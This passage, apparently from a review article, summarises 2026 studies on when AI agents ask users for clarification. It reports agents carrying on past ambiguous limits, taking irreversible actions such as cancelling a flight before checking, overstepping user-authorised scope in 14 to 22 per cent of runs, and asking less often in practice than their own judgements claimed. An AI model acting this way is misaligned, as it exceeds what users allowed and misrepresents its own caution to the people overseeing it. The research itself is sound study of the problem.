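| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |

The 4.7 per cent looks worse than it is, because an agent can hardly follow a rule that nobody told it. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because those agents had some sign of a limit and usually carried on anyway. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents' own questions had led to complete information, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when the constraints were ambiguous or missing. A missing goal gives the agent a reason to ask because it stops the work, but an agent can keep working when a limit is unclear. A system that loses its cap on gold but can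 still count electrical contacts could likewise carry on without asking.

Models also ask less often than their own judgements suggest. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and asked whether to go ahead or check with the user. When the models carried out the same tasks with simulated tools, all ten stopped to ask less often, and the rate for one fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. A designer who only asks a system what it would do could badly overestimate its caution. In a separate test, three of the models followed explicitly stated rules almost perfectly, so the difficulty seems to lie more in unclear permission than in following rules.

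Models vary widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

A system that always stops is useless, so asking more often isn't enough. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter. The best model got 59.5 per cent. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight before finding that there was no other seat to book. The equivalent for a resource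 limit would be using the gold before asking whether the limit allowed it.

Models often choose their questions poorly. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models planning tasks with missing facts. The models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41 per cent of similar facts that would not.

Agents seem to overstep their authority less often when they ask the user first. In 2026, some frontier models did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted the user first and in 21.6 per cent of the others. This correlation doesn't prove that asking kept the agents within their authority.

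Training may improve both when a system asks and what it asks. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that relied on prompting alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. The paper's training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards recognising which requests are ambiguous. Researchers must therefore know the correct answer and label the ambiguous requests in advance. They can do this for incomplete everyday requests, but when a discovery makes a limit unclear, there may be no correct answer until the designer decides on one.
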